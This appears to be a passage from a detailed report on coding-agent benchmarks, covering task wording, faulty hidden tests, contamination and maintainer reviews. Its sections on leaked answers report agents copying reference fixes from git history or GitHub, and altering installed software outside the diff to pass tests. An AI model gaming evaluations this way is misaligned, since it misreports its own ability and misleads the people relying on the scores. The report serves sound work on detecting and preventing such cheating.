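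Descriptions of what the code should do seem to reveal more of the solution than names do. For a task that adds a function to Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the short hint gives the function's name, its file and the inputs it takes. The full hint is 13 times as long and includes the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. The researchers found that names, locations and inputs improved the pass rate, and a language model judged that they did not reveal the solution. Adding descriptions improved the pass rate further, but the same model judged that they revealed parts of the solution. Another language model wrote those descriptions after seeing the reference patch, so the human-written text in SWE-Bench Pro might reveal more or less.

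Databricks engineers write each task from the pull request description. They state the goal and any constraints but remove the solution, including explanations of why a bug fix is the right one, because those would make the task too easy. Fullscript also keeps hints about the solution out of its task text, but it gives the model the instructions that engineers working on the repository would have. OpenAI writes its prompts by hand and includes hints that it doesn't explain, so it is largely unclear how much its task text helps the model.

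Vals AI's *vals-ai/valkyrie* gives a complete example from a benchmark of Vals AI's own code. The original change let users correct stored passwords and similar secrets when they restart a run. The task text specifies that new values must replace old ones with the same name, new names must be added, everything else must stay the same, and the result must be saved and used for the restarted run. The hidden test checks all of this. The best of 14 models solved 41 of the 46 tasks, and 11 models solved between 38 and 41. Precise instructions like these may be one reason the scores are so high and so close together. The repository is also almost entirely Python, a language in which Deng and colleagues found models generally do better.

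Jain argues that adding requirements makes a benchmark less accurate, because developers give agents short and often ambiguous requests. CursorBench deliberately keeps its descriptions short. Many solutions could satisfy such a description, so Cursor uses AI agents to grade the results. The short descriptions are closer to how people use Cursor's product, but outsiders have to trust the grading agents and the company that set them up.

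Even carefully written task descriptions can be incomplete. *TestJack* (2026) reports an audit of DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote the task text from scratch and reviewed it. The auditors classed 29 of its 113 tasks as underspecified. They counted a requirement as ambiguous if the text didn't state it and most of the models that had passed the task's original tests ignored it. That rule could be too generous to the models, since they might all overlook something a good engineer would consider obvious.

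### Benchmarks with the same label

These choices can make two benchmarks very different even when both claim to test the same kind of work. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, from September 2026, compares five public benchmarks, two made up mainly of bug fixes and three of new features. The researchers described each reference patch on three scales:

- **Spread** is how widely the change reaches across the repository. For the comparison between benchmarks, they used the share of the repository's folders that the changed files sit in.
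- **Novelty** is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines together. A patch that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces ten lines with ten others scores 0.5.
- **Centrality** combines how many other parts of the code are connected to the changed part, how often people have edited those files recently, and how large and complex the changed functions are.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three scales. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, the two bug-fix collections, differed on all three.

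The feature benchmarks differ partly because of how their builders made them. FEA-Bench uses pull requests that add new functions or classes, and it gives the model their inputs and intended behavior. FeatBench uses pull requests that modify existing functions and gives no such hints. FeatureBench removes working code for the model to restore, usually leaving the outlines of the missing functions in place. Its reference patches are therefore nearly all additions, but the model doesn't necessarily have to invent that much.

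The researchers then compared Claude Opus 4.6's patches with the reference patches on the 1,083 tasks it solved in Claude Code, counting files, lines and functions. Opus typically changed more than the original engineers on FeatBench, about the same amount on FEA-Bench, and less on FeatureBench. Hints may explain some of this, since a model that is told which functions to write is less likely to make other changes. But the benchmarks also use different repositories and different kinds of changes, and the researchers did not run the same tasks with and without hints. Some of the gap on FeatureBench may come from documentation, because comments and docstrings make up about a third of the lines in its reference patches and a model can often pass the tests without restoring them.

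The researchers suggest that a company choose a benchmark whose changes and task text resemble its own. A benchmark that supplies the names and inputs of new functions is realistic if the company's engineers usually agree on these before handing over the work. If they hand over a sentence from a customer instead, that benchmark doesn't test the search for the right code or much of the design.

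## Grading with hidden tests, and how the tests go wrong

In the invented example, the engineer who fixed the retry loop wrote her test to protect her own change. If a colleague later breaks the limit, the test fails and alerts the team. The test checks for an error named ReadLimitError, which is fine for that purpose because she chose the name and it is already in the code. But a benchmark uses the same test to judge code she has never seen, written by a model that may not have been given the name.

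If the model limits the retries correctly but calls the error TooManyRetriesError, the tests fail a correct change, which is called a false rejection. The same test can also produce a false acceptance, where a wrong or incomplete change passes. The test makes every read fail and checks only for the error, so a loader that gives up at the first failure without retrying would pass.

Passing the developers' tests doesn't prove that a change is correct, as Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-ABS*. They also write that a correct change must pass those tests, but when OpenAI audited two benchmarks in 2026, it found that correct changes can fail.

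### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified partly to get rid of overly specific tests, but it missed some. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a second look at 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 of them:

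- **Narrow tests** (35.5%) insist on details of one implementation. One task asks for a fix to pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, because it ignores the type hints in that code. The original engineer wrote a function called get_annotation as part of the fix, and the test file imports it by name. The task text never mentions it. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name gets an import error before any of the tests in the file can run.
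- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check for things the task text didn't ask for. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues with the same function. The task text describes one of them, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem they had read about and failed on the other two.
- **Other flaws** (5.1%) fit neither group.

The 59.4% covers only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. Models tend to fail tasks with unfair tests, so these tasks are more likely than the rest to have them. If none of the other 362 tasks had unfair tests, the share for the whole set would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The real share is probably somewhat higher, but o3 solved those other tasks consistently, so their tests must accept at least some correct solutions.

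Selecting tasks that o3 failed also hides cases where the tests accept wrong solutions. If a task's tests accepted almost anything, o3 would have passed it every time, and the reviewers would never have seen it.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. This time OpenAI screened the whole public set with an automated filter, which used the task texts, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as suspicious. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

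In one review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, worked inside each repository. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the task text from ones an attentive engineer could fill. After several repeats, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgment, labeling 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The "about 30%" lies between the two figures.

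OpenAI describes four main types of flaw:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details that the task text doesn't specify, like the narrow tests in the February audit.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer. OpenAI had counted these as wide tests.
- **Misleading prompts** point to behavior that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, where the task text calls for one space and the hidden test expects two.
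- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete one can pass.

The first three make a task harder to pass, while the last makes it easier. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. The two reviews agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases.

The estimate could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not select. The filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, which seems a poor way to find tasks that are too easy to pass.

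The estimate is also OpenAI's own, and OpenAI had a stake in the result. According to The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in an index of coding agents, against 64 to 84 on other tests. When the firm behind the index replaced SWE-Bench Pro in June, GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Opus 4.8. On the other hand, OpenAI had to retract advice it had given five months earlier, which was somewhat embarrassing for the company.

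Outside checks suggest the estimate is in the right range, though none is strong. The day after OpenAI's February recommendation, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. One task came from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The original engineer had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" do the same thing as "is one of", and the tests required this behavior, so a model that wrote the operator correctly would fail. A later commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

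The other check comes from Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE. It took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran 10 model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each attempt solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the tests rejected correct changes 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve benefits if SWE-Bench Pro looks bad, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

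### Wrong changes that pass

False acceptances are harder to notice, because people have little reason to investigate a success. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) investigated 877 passing patches that three coding tools had produced for SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. The researchers also ran all the other test files in each repository. They ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces, and reran the relevant tests 20 times on the reference patch to exclude any that failed at random. Of the 877 accepted patches, 68 (7.8%) broke something the developers already had a test for. The tools' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average, and the best tool's score fell from 62.2% to 57.0%.

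The researchers then looked for errors that no existing test would catch. They had a language model write tests that pass with the reference patch and fail with the tool's patch, or the reverse. These tests showed a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51. From this sample they estimated that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, and that accepting them had raised the tools' scores by a little over six points. The 11% figure would be higher if many of the undecided patches were wrong.

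Yu and colleagues found a larger effect with newer tools. They took 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and had GPT-5 strengthen the tests. GPT-5 first wrote tests for parts of the changed code that the old tests never ran. It then wrote slightly faulty versions of the reference patch that still passed the tests, and added new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the accepted patches. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

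Some of those rejections may be unfair. The researchers inspected the new tests by hand and corrected those for 53 of the 500 tasks, which were too strict. Leaving out those tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, about 15% of the total. A test that looks fair can still be debatable. In one Django task, the code has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The original test tries only a text password, and 25 patches passed it although they would fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer using OpenAI's categories might call the new test too wide.

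SWE-Bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests don't seem to be better. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, average scores fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* suggests a reason. One of the benchmark's tasks, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. The engineer had apparently updated old tests to fit the new code without adding one for the new feature. Anyone who builds a benchmark by looking for merged changes with edited tests will collect cases like this.

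How much models benefit from weak tests is less clear. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and succeeded on 28.5% of the tasks. In 134 leaderboard submissions, models scored about 14 points higher on the tasks where a wrong patch passed than on the others, even among tasks people rated equally difficult. Weak tests are a natural explanation, but the tasks could also be easier in ways the ratings missed.

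### What the errors do to a pass rate

The two kinds of error push the score in opposite directions, but they don't simply cancel out. Let *t* be the share of a model's attempts that are truly correct, *r* the share of correct attempts that the tests reject, and *a* the share of wrong attempts that they accept. Among the correct attempts, a share of 1 − *r* passes, which adds *t*(1 − *r*) to the score. Wrong attempts make up 1 − *t* of the total, and those that slip through add (1 − *t*)*a*. So

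observed pass rate = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a*.

Suppose the tests reject 20% of correct solutions (*r* = 0.20) and accept 10% of wrong ones (*a* = 0.10), which is close to Datacurve's figures. A model that is right 70% of the time then scores 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 59%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 73%. The 20-point difference in accuracy becomes a 14-point difference in score.

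| Truly correct | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 100% | 80% |

With these error rates, the tests overstate a model's performance when its true success rate *t* is below *a*/(*r* + *a*), here one third, and understate it when *t* is higher. The measured gain between two models is 1 − *r* − *a* times the true gain, here 0.70, and a perfect model would score 80%.

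If hidden tests reject a fraction *r* of correct attempts and accept a fraction *a* of incorrect ones, the true share of correct attempts is *t* = (observed − *a*)/(1 − *r* − *a*), where "observed" is the measured pass rate. Small changes in the error rates can change the result considerably. With *a* at 0.10, an observed pass rate of 73% means that 90% of attempts were correct if *r* is 0.20, and about 97% if *r* is 0.25. Few benchmarks have estimates of *r* precise enough to distinguish these two cases.

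Some published figures can't be used directly in the formula either. Wang and colleagues' 11% is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which equals (1 − *t*)*a* divided by the observed rate, not *a* itself. For the model that scores 59%, *a* is 10%, but only about 5% of its accepted patches are wrong.

The formula also uses the same error rates for every model, but they probably differ. A model that knows a project's conventions will guess more of the names that strict tests require, which lowers its *r*. As models improve, their wrong attempts may also become more nearly right and so harder for weak tests to catch, which would raise *a*.

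### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If 30% of SWE-Bench Pro were impossible, no model could honestly score more than 70%. Yet OpenAI reports in the same post that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best score on Deng and colleagues' own leaderboard is 61.5%, so the scores that conflict with the 70% limit were obtained elsewhere.

A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks solved out of 731. If the agents' count of 200 broken tasks is right, 531 tasks are sound, so a model with this score passed at least 56 broken tasks even if it solved every sound one. With the engineers' count of 249, it passed at least 105. Realistically, a model would miss some sound tasks, and if it missed 5% of them, it would have to pass about 25 more broken ones to get the same score.

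Part of the answer is that "broken" includes tasks that are too easy. The 4.1% and 9.4% of tasks with low-coverage tests come to about 30 and 69. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers' count. Those tasks have flaws that should have made them harder.

Some correct submissions may still pass strict tests, since OpenAI writes that these tests reject "many" of them, not all. For example, a model might follow the project's naming habits and happen to choose the name that the test expects. Some labels may also be wrong, because reviewers can overlook a clue in the code that a model finds.

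A model may also pass a hidden test because it had access to the answer. A copy of the reference patch passes even an unreasonably strict test, because the engineer wrote the test to fit that patch, so access to the answer helps most on the tasks that are otherwise unfair. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, which found that the model had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of them. Its score dropped sharply when the testers blocked access to the sources of those fixes. Remembering the answer can have the same effect. OpenAI's February audit found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a required name from the project's release notes.

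The most direct evidence is on retrieved answers, and weak tests could explain a good part of the excess. There is much less evidence on lucky guesses and wrong labels. Measuring pass rates separately for broken and sound tasks, with models unable to retrieve the answers, would help settle the question. If models still passed many tasks with strict tests, OpenAI's reviewers were probably too quick to call those tasks broken.

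### Repairing the tests

The simplest fix is to run every test in the repository. This would have caught the 68 patches that Wang and colleagues found. However, it takes more computing time and some work to remove tests that fail at random, and it doesn't reduce false rejections.

A builder can find overly strict tests by checking whether they reject any of several correct solutions, instead of trying only the reference patch. Paying engineers to solve every task three or four times would be expensive. Models' attempts are much cheaper, but someone has to decide which are correct. Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each altered patch was equivalent to the reference patch, then relaxed the tests that rejected equivalent ones. Their whole process cost $4.98 for each task whose tests it strengthened, or about $1,250 for all 251. The manual check of all 500 tasks probably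 cost more, but without it the 53 overly strict sets of tests would have stayed in.

Stating the required names in the task text prevents failures like the one over ReadLimitError, but each added sentence could contradict a test. SWE-Bench Pro already lists requirements and names, and OpenAI still found strict tests and misleading prompts in it. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, many of the requirements also go well beyond what the tests check. A model can work on them without affecting its score.

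Human review helps, but it's slow. The July campaign required about 1,430 individual reviews to cover 286 tasks. Reviewers also missed a lot in SWE-Bench Pro, where people had already checked the tests, and in SWE-bench Verified, where three people reviewed each task. Tests can also go out of date after a review. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues removed some that passed only if the year was 2025.

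Reviewers probably find more faulty tests when they can read failed attempts. In Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, Thierry Donneau-Golencer writes that an overly strict test is hard to spot from the task text alone and much easier to see next to five different attempts, including good ones that fail. Companies that test models on their own code can also often ask the engineer who made the original change whether a different solution would have been acceptable.

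A more drastic fix is to write new tasks and tests. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tests as hand-written checks of what the code does, whatever its design. By Datacurve's own count, the tests reject 1.1% of correct changes and accept 0.3% of wrong ones. Hand-written tests can still go wrong. *Auditing DeepSWE* found a reference solution that repeatedly failed its own test, for reasons still unknown. The bigger drawback for a company is that the new tasks aren't changes its engineers needed. It can avoid this by keeping its own merged changes and rewriting only the tests, as Databricks did for some of its tasks.

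The last option is to have a language model grade the change against written criteria, which also works when the old code no longer runs. Faros AI sells a grader that uses a weighted checklist for each task to score patches from 0 to 1, with the name of the model that wrote each patch hidden. The company tested it on 509 patches for about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Another language model then examined the 152 patches that failed the tests but scored above the average for passing patches. To guard against bad checklists, Faros AI also scored the official fix for each task. If the official fix also scored badly, the checklist was at fault.

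In 23% of the 152 cases, the tests wrongly rejected a valid solution that used a different design. In 47%, the largest group, the patch had the right idea but also a fault such as a broken import. In another 7%, the patch made the requested change but broke something else. In about a fifth, the grader mistakenly gave high marks to code with broken imports or unfinished parts.

The near misses show that partial credit can give a high score to a patch that doesn't work. A patch with a broken import may be one line from working, and a score of 0.8 is useful for comparing models, but an engineer who merged the patch would have to fix it before the program would run. A grader like this is better used alongside tests than in place of them, and Faros AI also recommends using more than one measure. The company tried to find broken tasks by looking for disagreements between the grader and the tests,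 but these were spread too evenly across sound and broken tasks to be a reliable signal.

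## Keeping the known answer out of reach

Even accurate tests can't distinguish a model that works out a change from one that copies it. In the invented retry example, the engineer's fix is in the repository's later history and on the page of her pull request. If the company publishes its data loader as a package, every later version also contains the fix. A model that finds any of these during its attempt can submit her code, including ReadLimitError.

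Closing off these places does nothing about contamination, since a model that learned the fix in training doesn't need to look it up.

### Answers within reach during an attempt

Superconductor, a company that sells a workspace for coding agents, builds benchmarks from its customers' merged changes and from its own. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran reports that the company audited 339 attempts at 10 of its own changes. In 49 of them (14%), the agent had found the original solution. It reused the code directly in 32 of those attempts, and read and relied on it without copying in the other 17.

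Some models did this far more than others. Grok 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 49 cases, in only 30 attempts, while GPT-5.4 had none. The leak therefore changed the ranking as well as the scores. When Superconductor closed the routes and reran the benchmark, the top entry, Grok 4.5 in Cursor's harness at its highest effort setting, fell to eighth place. With only 10 tasks, chance could explain some of the drop, but this entry also had one of the highest counts of retrieved solutions.

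Public benchmarks have had the same problem. According to Morph, which sells access to coding models, a Mini-SWE-Agent user reported on March 18, 2026 that the packaged SWE-Bench Pro repositories included their full history, which contained the fixes. The user ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 tasks and found that it exploited the history in 21% of them. An older harness, SWE-agent, left the history out when it listed files, so models were less likely to notice it. The Mini-SWE-Agent maintainers closed the report six days after it was filed.

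The top five models on Deng and colleagues' public leaderboard ran in Mini-SWE-Agent. According to Morph, Scale AI hasn't said whether it used a version with the fix, so it's unclear whether the flaw raised those scores. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran two of the same models in a different harness, apparently with the history hidden and GitHub blocked. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scores well below its result on Scale's leaderboard (50.5% versus 59.1%), but Opus 4.6 scores higher (56.7% versus 51.9%). The harnesses differ too much for this comparison to show whether the flaw raised Scale's scores.

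A better way to measure the effect of a leak is to run the same model with and without access to the leaked answers. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a revised public set from Scale AI and Reflection AI. While preparing it, they found that one leading model had copied the reference patch word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The 114 it no longer solved amount to about 16 percentage points on a set of 731 tasks. Counting every copied solution as a failure would have lowered the score by 48 points and far overstated the leak's effect, because the model could solve most of those tasks without GitHub.

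### Signs of a leak, and safeguards

Using Git, the tool that manages a repository's history, is not suspicious in itself. Engineers use it routinely, and the agents used it in all 339 of Superconductor's attempts. A log entry about the merged change, or about any commit made after the starting state, is much stronger evidence that an agent found the known answer. So is a patch that matches the reference in details missing from the task text. Superconductor began its audit after one solution looked too much like the original.

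Contact with sites that host code is another, weaker sign. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted such sites in 32 of 642 attempts, and in 25 of those it downloaded the repository the task came from. Traces can also turn up in finished results. Morph reports that someone who had submitted a score of 570 out of 731 to Scale asked Scale not to publish it, partly because 371 of the results contained traces that matched later public code or public tests.

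A leak can also show up in how results change after a builder closes it. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after the builders blocked access to the known answers, while only 15 failures became passes. Random variation between two runs would produce about as many changes in each direction.

Builders differ in how much they block:

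- Superconductor keeps the history from before the starting state, because engineers use it in their work. It deletes everything later and blocks GitHub. In the new logs it found no reference to later commits, although two agents had tried to fetch more history.
- CAIS gives the model a repository with no history except a single starting commit, and also blocks GitHub. It warns that the official copies of the benchmark may still lack these protections and that stronger models may find other ways around them.
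- Dan and colleagues remove the fix from the history and let the model's workspace contact only the server that runs the model. They also turn off any web tools that the harness runs elsewhere.

Removing network access is the safest approach, because a list of blocked sites can miss one, such as a site that offers a later version of the package. It is also less realistic, since an engineer can look up documentation and install software. Dan and colleagues had to add details such as the lack of network access to five task descriptions.

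They also grade each patch in a fresh copy of the repository. Some agents that couldn't fetch a fix had instead changed the installed software around the code. Those changes wouldn't appear in the diff, but a fresh copy discards them.

Companies that test models on private code need similar protections, because the pull request page is often on an internal site that the harness can reach. When Meta reverses one change on top of today's code, the model may also be able to work out the change from later code that depends on it. OpenAI starts each task from a branch that predates the change, but it doesn't say whether the model's copy of the repository also contains later commits.

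### Answers learned in training

Logs can't show what was in a model's training data, so OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified looked for memorized answers by having GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed about the task. GPT-5 had access to the reference patch and could have leaked it in its questions, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the cases OpenAI published.

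OpenAI published one example for each model:

- **GPT-5.2** saw a fragment of a task about logins without a username and produced the exact fix. This included a check for a missing password, which the fragment didn't mention.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the file and method behind a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library. It recited the four lines of working code that the fix had removed and the comment above them.
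- **Gemini 3 Flash** had only a task's ID, but it reproduced details of the task text and the fix, down to the line numbers.

The Gemini example is the most convincing, because nobody could infer those line numbers from an ID. The Astropy example is weaker evidence that Opus had seen the fix, because the lines it reproduced were in Astropy's public code until the fix removed them. Opus may have learned them from the old code, which would still help it find the right place to edit.

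OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination, which makes it hard to estimate the effect on scores. It found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen. But a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted for it may not recall it during an ordinary attempt, and it might have solved the task without having seen the fix. When OpenAI used the same method on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch.

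Benchmark builders can reduce contamination by replacing old tasks with new ones, because a model can't have learned a fix merged after its training data ends. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a system that continually and automatically collects tasks from GitHub for this reason. The tasks follow the SWE-bench pattern, according to Nebius' *Behind SWE-rebench*. The SWE-rebench team runs every model itself with the same simple harness and prompts, so that differences between harnesses don't affect the comparison.

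A second version of SWE-rebench followed in 2026, and in October Dan and colleagues listed the project among the benchmarks that continuously collect new tasks. The builders have to keep collecting because a task that was new to one model may be in the next one's training data. New tasks also don't stop a model from looking up the fix during the attempt, since the pull request is already public. A company with a busy repository is in a better position, because its engineers produce new private tasks every week.

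### The gap between public and private scores

SWE-Bench Pro allows a rough check on contamination because its tasks come from both public projects and private startup code. Four models have run on both sets in Mini-SWE-Agent. The public scores below were still current on Scale's leaderboard in late October 2026. The private scores come from Morph, which took them from Scale's private leaderboard in September.

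| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 |

All four models did worse on the private code, by about 10 points on average. The gap for Opus could be due to chance. If Opus's two scores vary independently, the margin of error on their difference is √(3.6² + 6.1²), or about 7 points. The other three gaps are larger than their margins.

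Some older comparisons show a much larger gap between public and private tasks, but they are misleading. An early version of Deng and colleagues' paper reported that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones. A later version raises the public score to 42.7% and leaves the private score at 9.1%. Scale AI had found that its limits on cost and turns were lowering models' scores, and it announced new runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. It seems to have rerun the public tasks and kept the old private score, so most of the apparent 34-point gap probably comes from the new limits.

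Contamination could explain the gaps in the table, but so could harder private code, which is how Deng and colleagues explained the gaps in their first results. The private tasks could also have more faulty tests, which OpenAI's audit of the public set wouldn't have found.

Familiarity with a project is a third possibility, between skill and contamination. A model may know how a well-known open-source project organizes its code without having seen the fix. That would raise its public score but wouldn't help much with a startup's code. For a company that wants to use the model on private code, the lower score is probably the better guide, whatever the cause.

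GPT-5.4 lost about 11 points more than Opus 4.6 on the private tasks. If those tasks were just harder, we might expect every model to lose about the same amount, so the difference could mean that GPT-5.4 had learned more from the public projects. But the margins of error are wide, and unfamiliar code may also give some models more trouble than others.

### When a laboratory tests models on its own code

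Startup code is useful for this comparison because AI developers are unlikely to have trained on it. That is less certain for an AI developer's own repository, because training on it would make the model more useful to the company's engineers.

The answers could also reach the training data indirectly. An engineer might ask the company's model for help with the retry limit, correct its first attempt and merge the result. If the company later trains a new model on such conversations, that model could learn the fix even if the repository was excluded from its training data. Design documents and internal discussions could also reveal the fix. To keep the answers out of the training data, the company would have to filter out all of these as well as the merged change.

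Training a model on the older code isn't necessarily unfair. An experienced engineer at the company also knows the codebase, so a test of how well a model could do her job might reasonably allow it the same knowledge. But if the model has seen the particular change it has to make, its score is a poor measure of how well it would make a change nobody has written yet.

OpenAI writes in the February audit that models must never train on the problems and solutions used to evaluate them, and compares such training to giving students the exam in advance. But that passage is about public benchmarks. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it trains on its internal repository, or whether it keeps the changes in OpenAI PRs and Monorepo-Bench out of its training data. It may well keep them out, but outsiders can't check.

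The published results give little evidence about whether models had learned the answers. OpenAI reported only small differences between recent models on Monorepo-Bench. A sudden jump in scores might have suggested that a new model had learned the answers, but scores would also stay level if all of those models had seen the same changes.

OpenAI could test for contamination without publishing any code. It could question its models about the internal tasks, as it did with SWE-bench Verified, and report how many fixes they recited. It could also compare pass rates on changes merged before and after a model's training cutoff. If the model did much better on the older changes, and engineers who hadn't seen the scores rated both groups as equally hard, contamination would be a likely explanation. Outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI about the dates, unless it let an independent evaluator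 check them.

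## From passing the tests to a change that would be merged

Suppose a model's solution to the invented retry task passes every hidden test. The loader stops after five retries and raises ReadLimitError. But the model wrote a new function for limiting retries when the repository already had one that other parts of the program use. It also reordered the imports in two unrelated files. SWE-bench would count this as a success. The engineer's colleague would probably ask for changes, because the team would now have two pieces of retry code to maintain and the stray edits make the diff harder to check.

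These problems might take ten minutes to fix, but a benchmark attempt ends when the model submits its patch. Hidden tests don't detect them, so the patch can still pass, but a reviewer who can only accept or reject it has to count it as a failure. Its value to the team is probably somewhere between a pass and a failure.

### METR's study with maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared the two standards. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The code came from Epoch AI's existing runs of five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from September 2025.

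The maintainers worked in GitHub, on private copies of their repositories restored to the code each patch started from. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted it or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. The projects' automated checks no longer ran on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favours the models because a maintainer would normally expect a fix to come with a test.

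METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the hidden tests. This could be unfair to the models, because OpenAI's audit found dozens of SWE-bench Verified tasks with overly strict tests. The maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where a valid patch had failed the tests. Those 31 weren't a random sample, but correcting for the error rate estimated from them hardly changed the results.

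### The human baseline

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human changes about 90% of the way to mergeable. METR concludes that the final decision depends partly on the reviewer's taste.

To allow for this, it divides each model's merge rate by the human rate. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test scores stay the same, because every human change passes the tests. If that model passes the tests on 65% of the tasks, the adjustment reduces the gap between its two scores from 31 points to 15.

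The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. It also depends on only 47 patches, so the margin of error on the 68% is about 13 points either way, and the adjusted score in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

### How large the gap was

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, and the merge rates were about a third to a half of the test scores. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

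The uncertain human baseline can't explain the whole gap between passing the tests and being merged. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so an unadjusted gap of 34.9 points implies that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 21%. If the true human merge rate were 55%, the models' adjusted merge rate would be 38%, still 18 points below their test pass rate.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

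| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, judged by tests | Time horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
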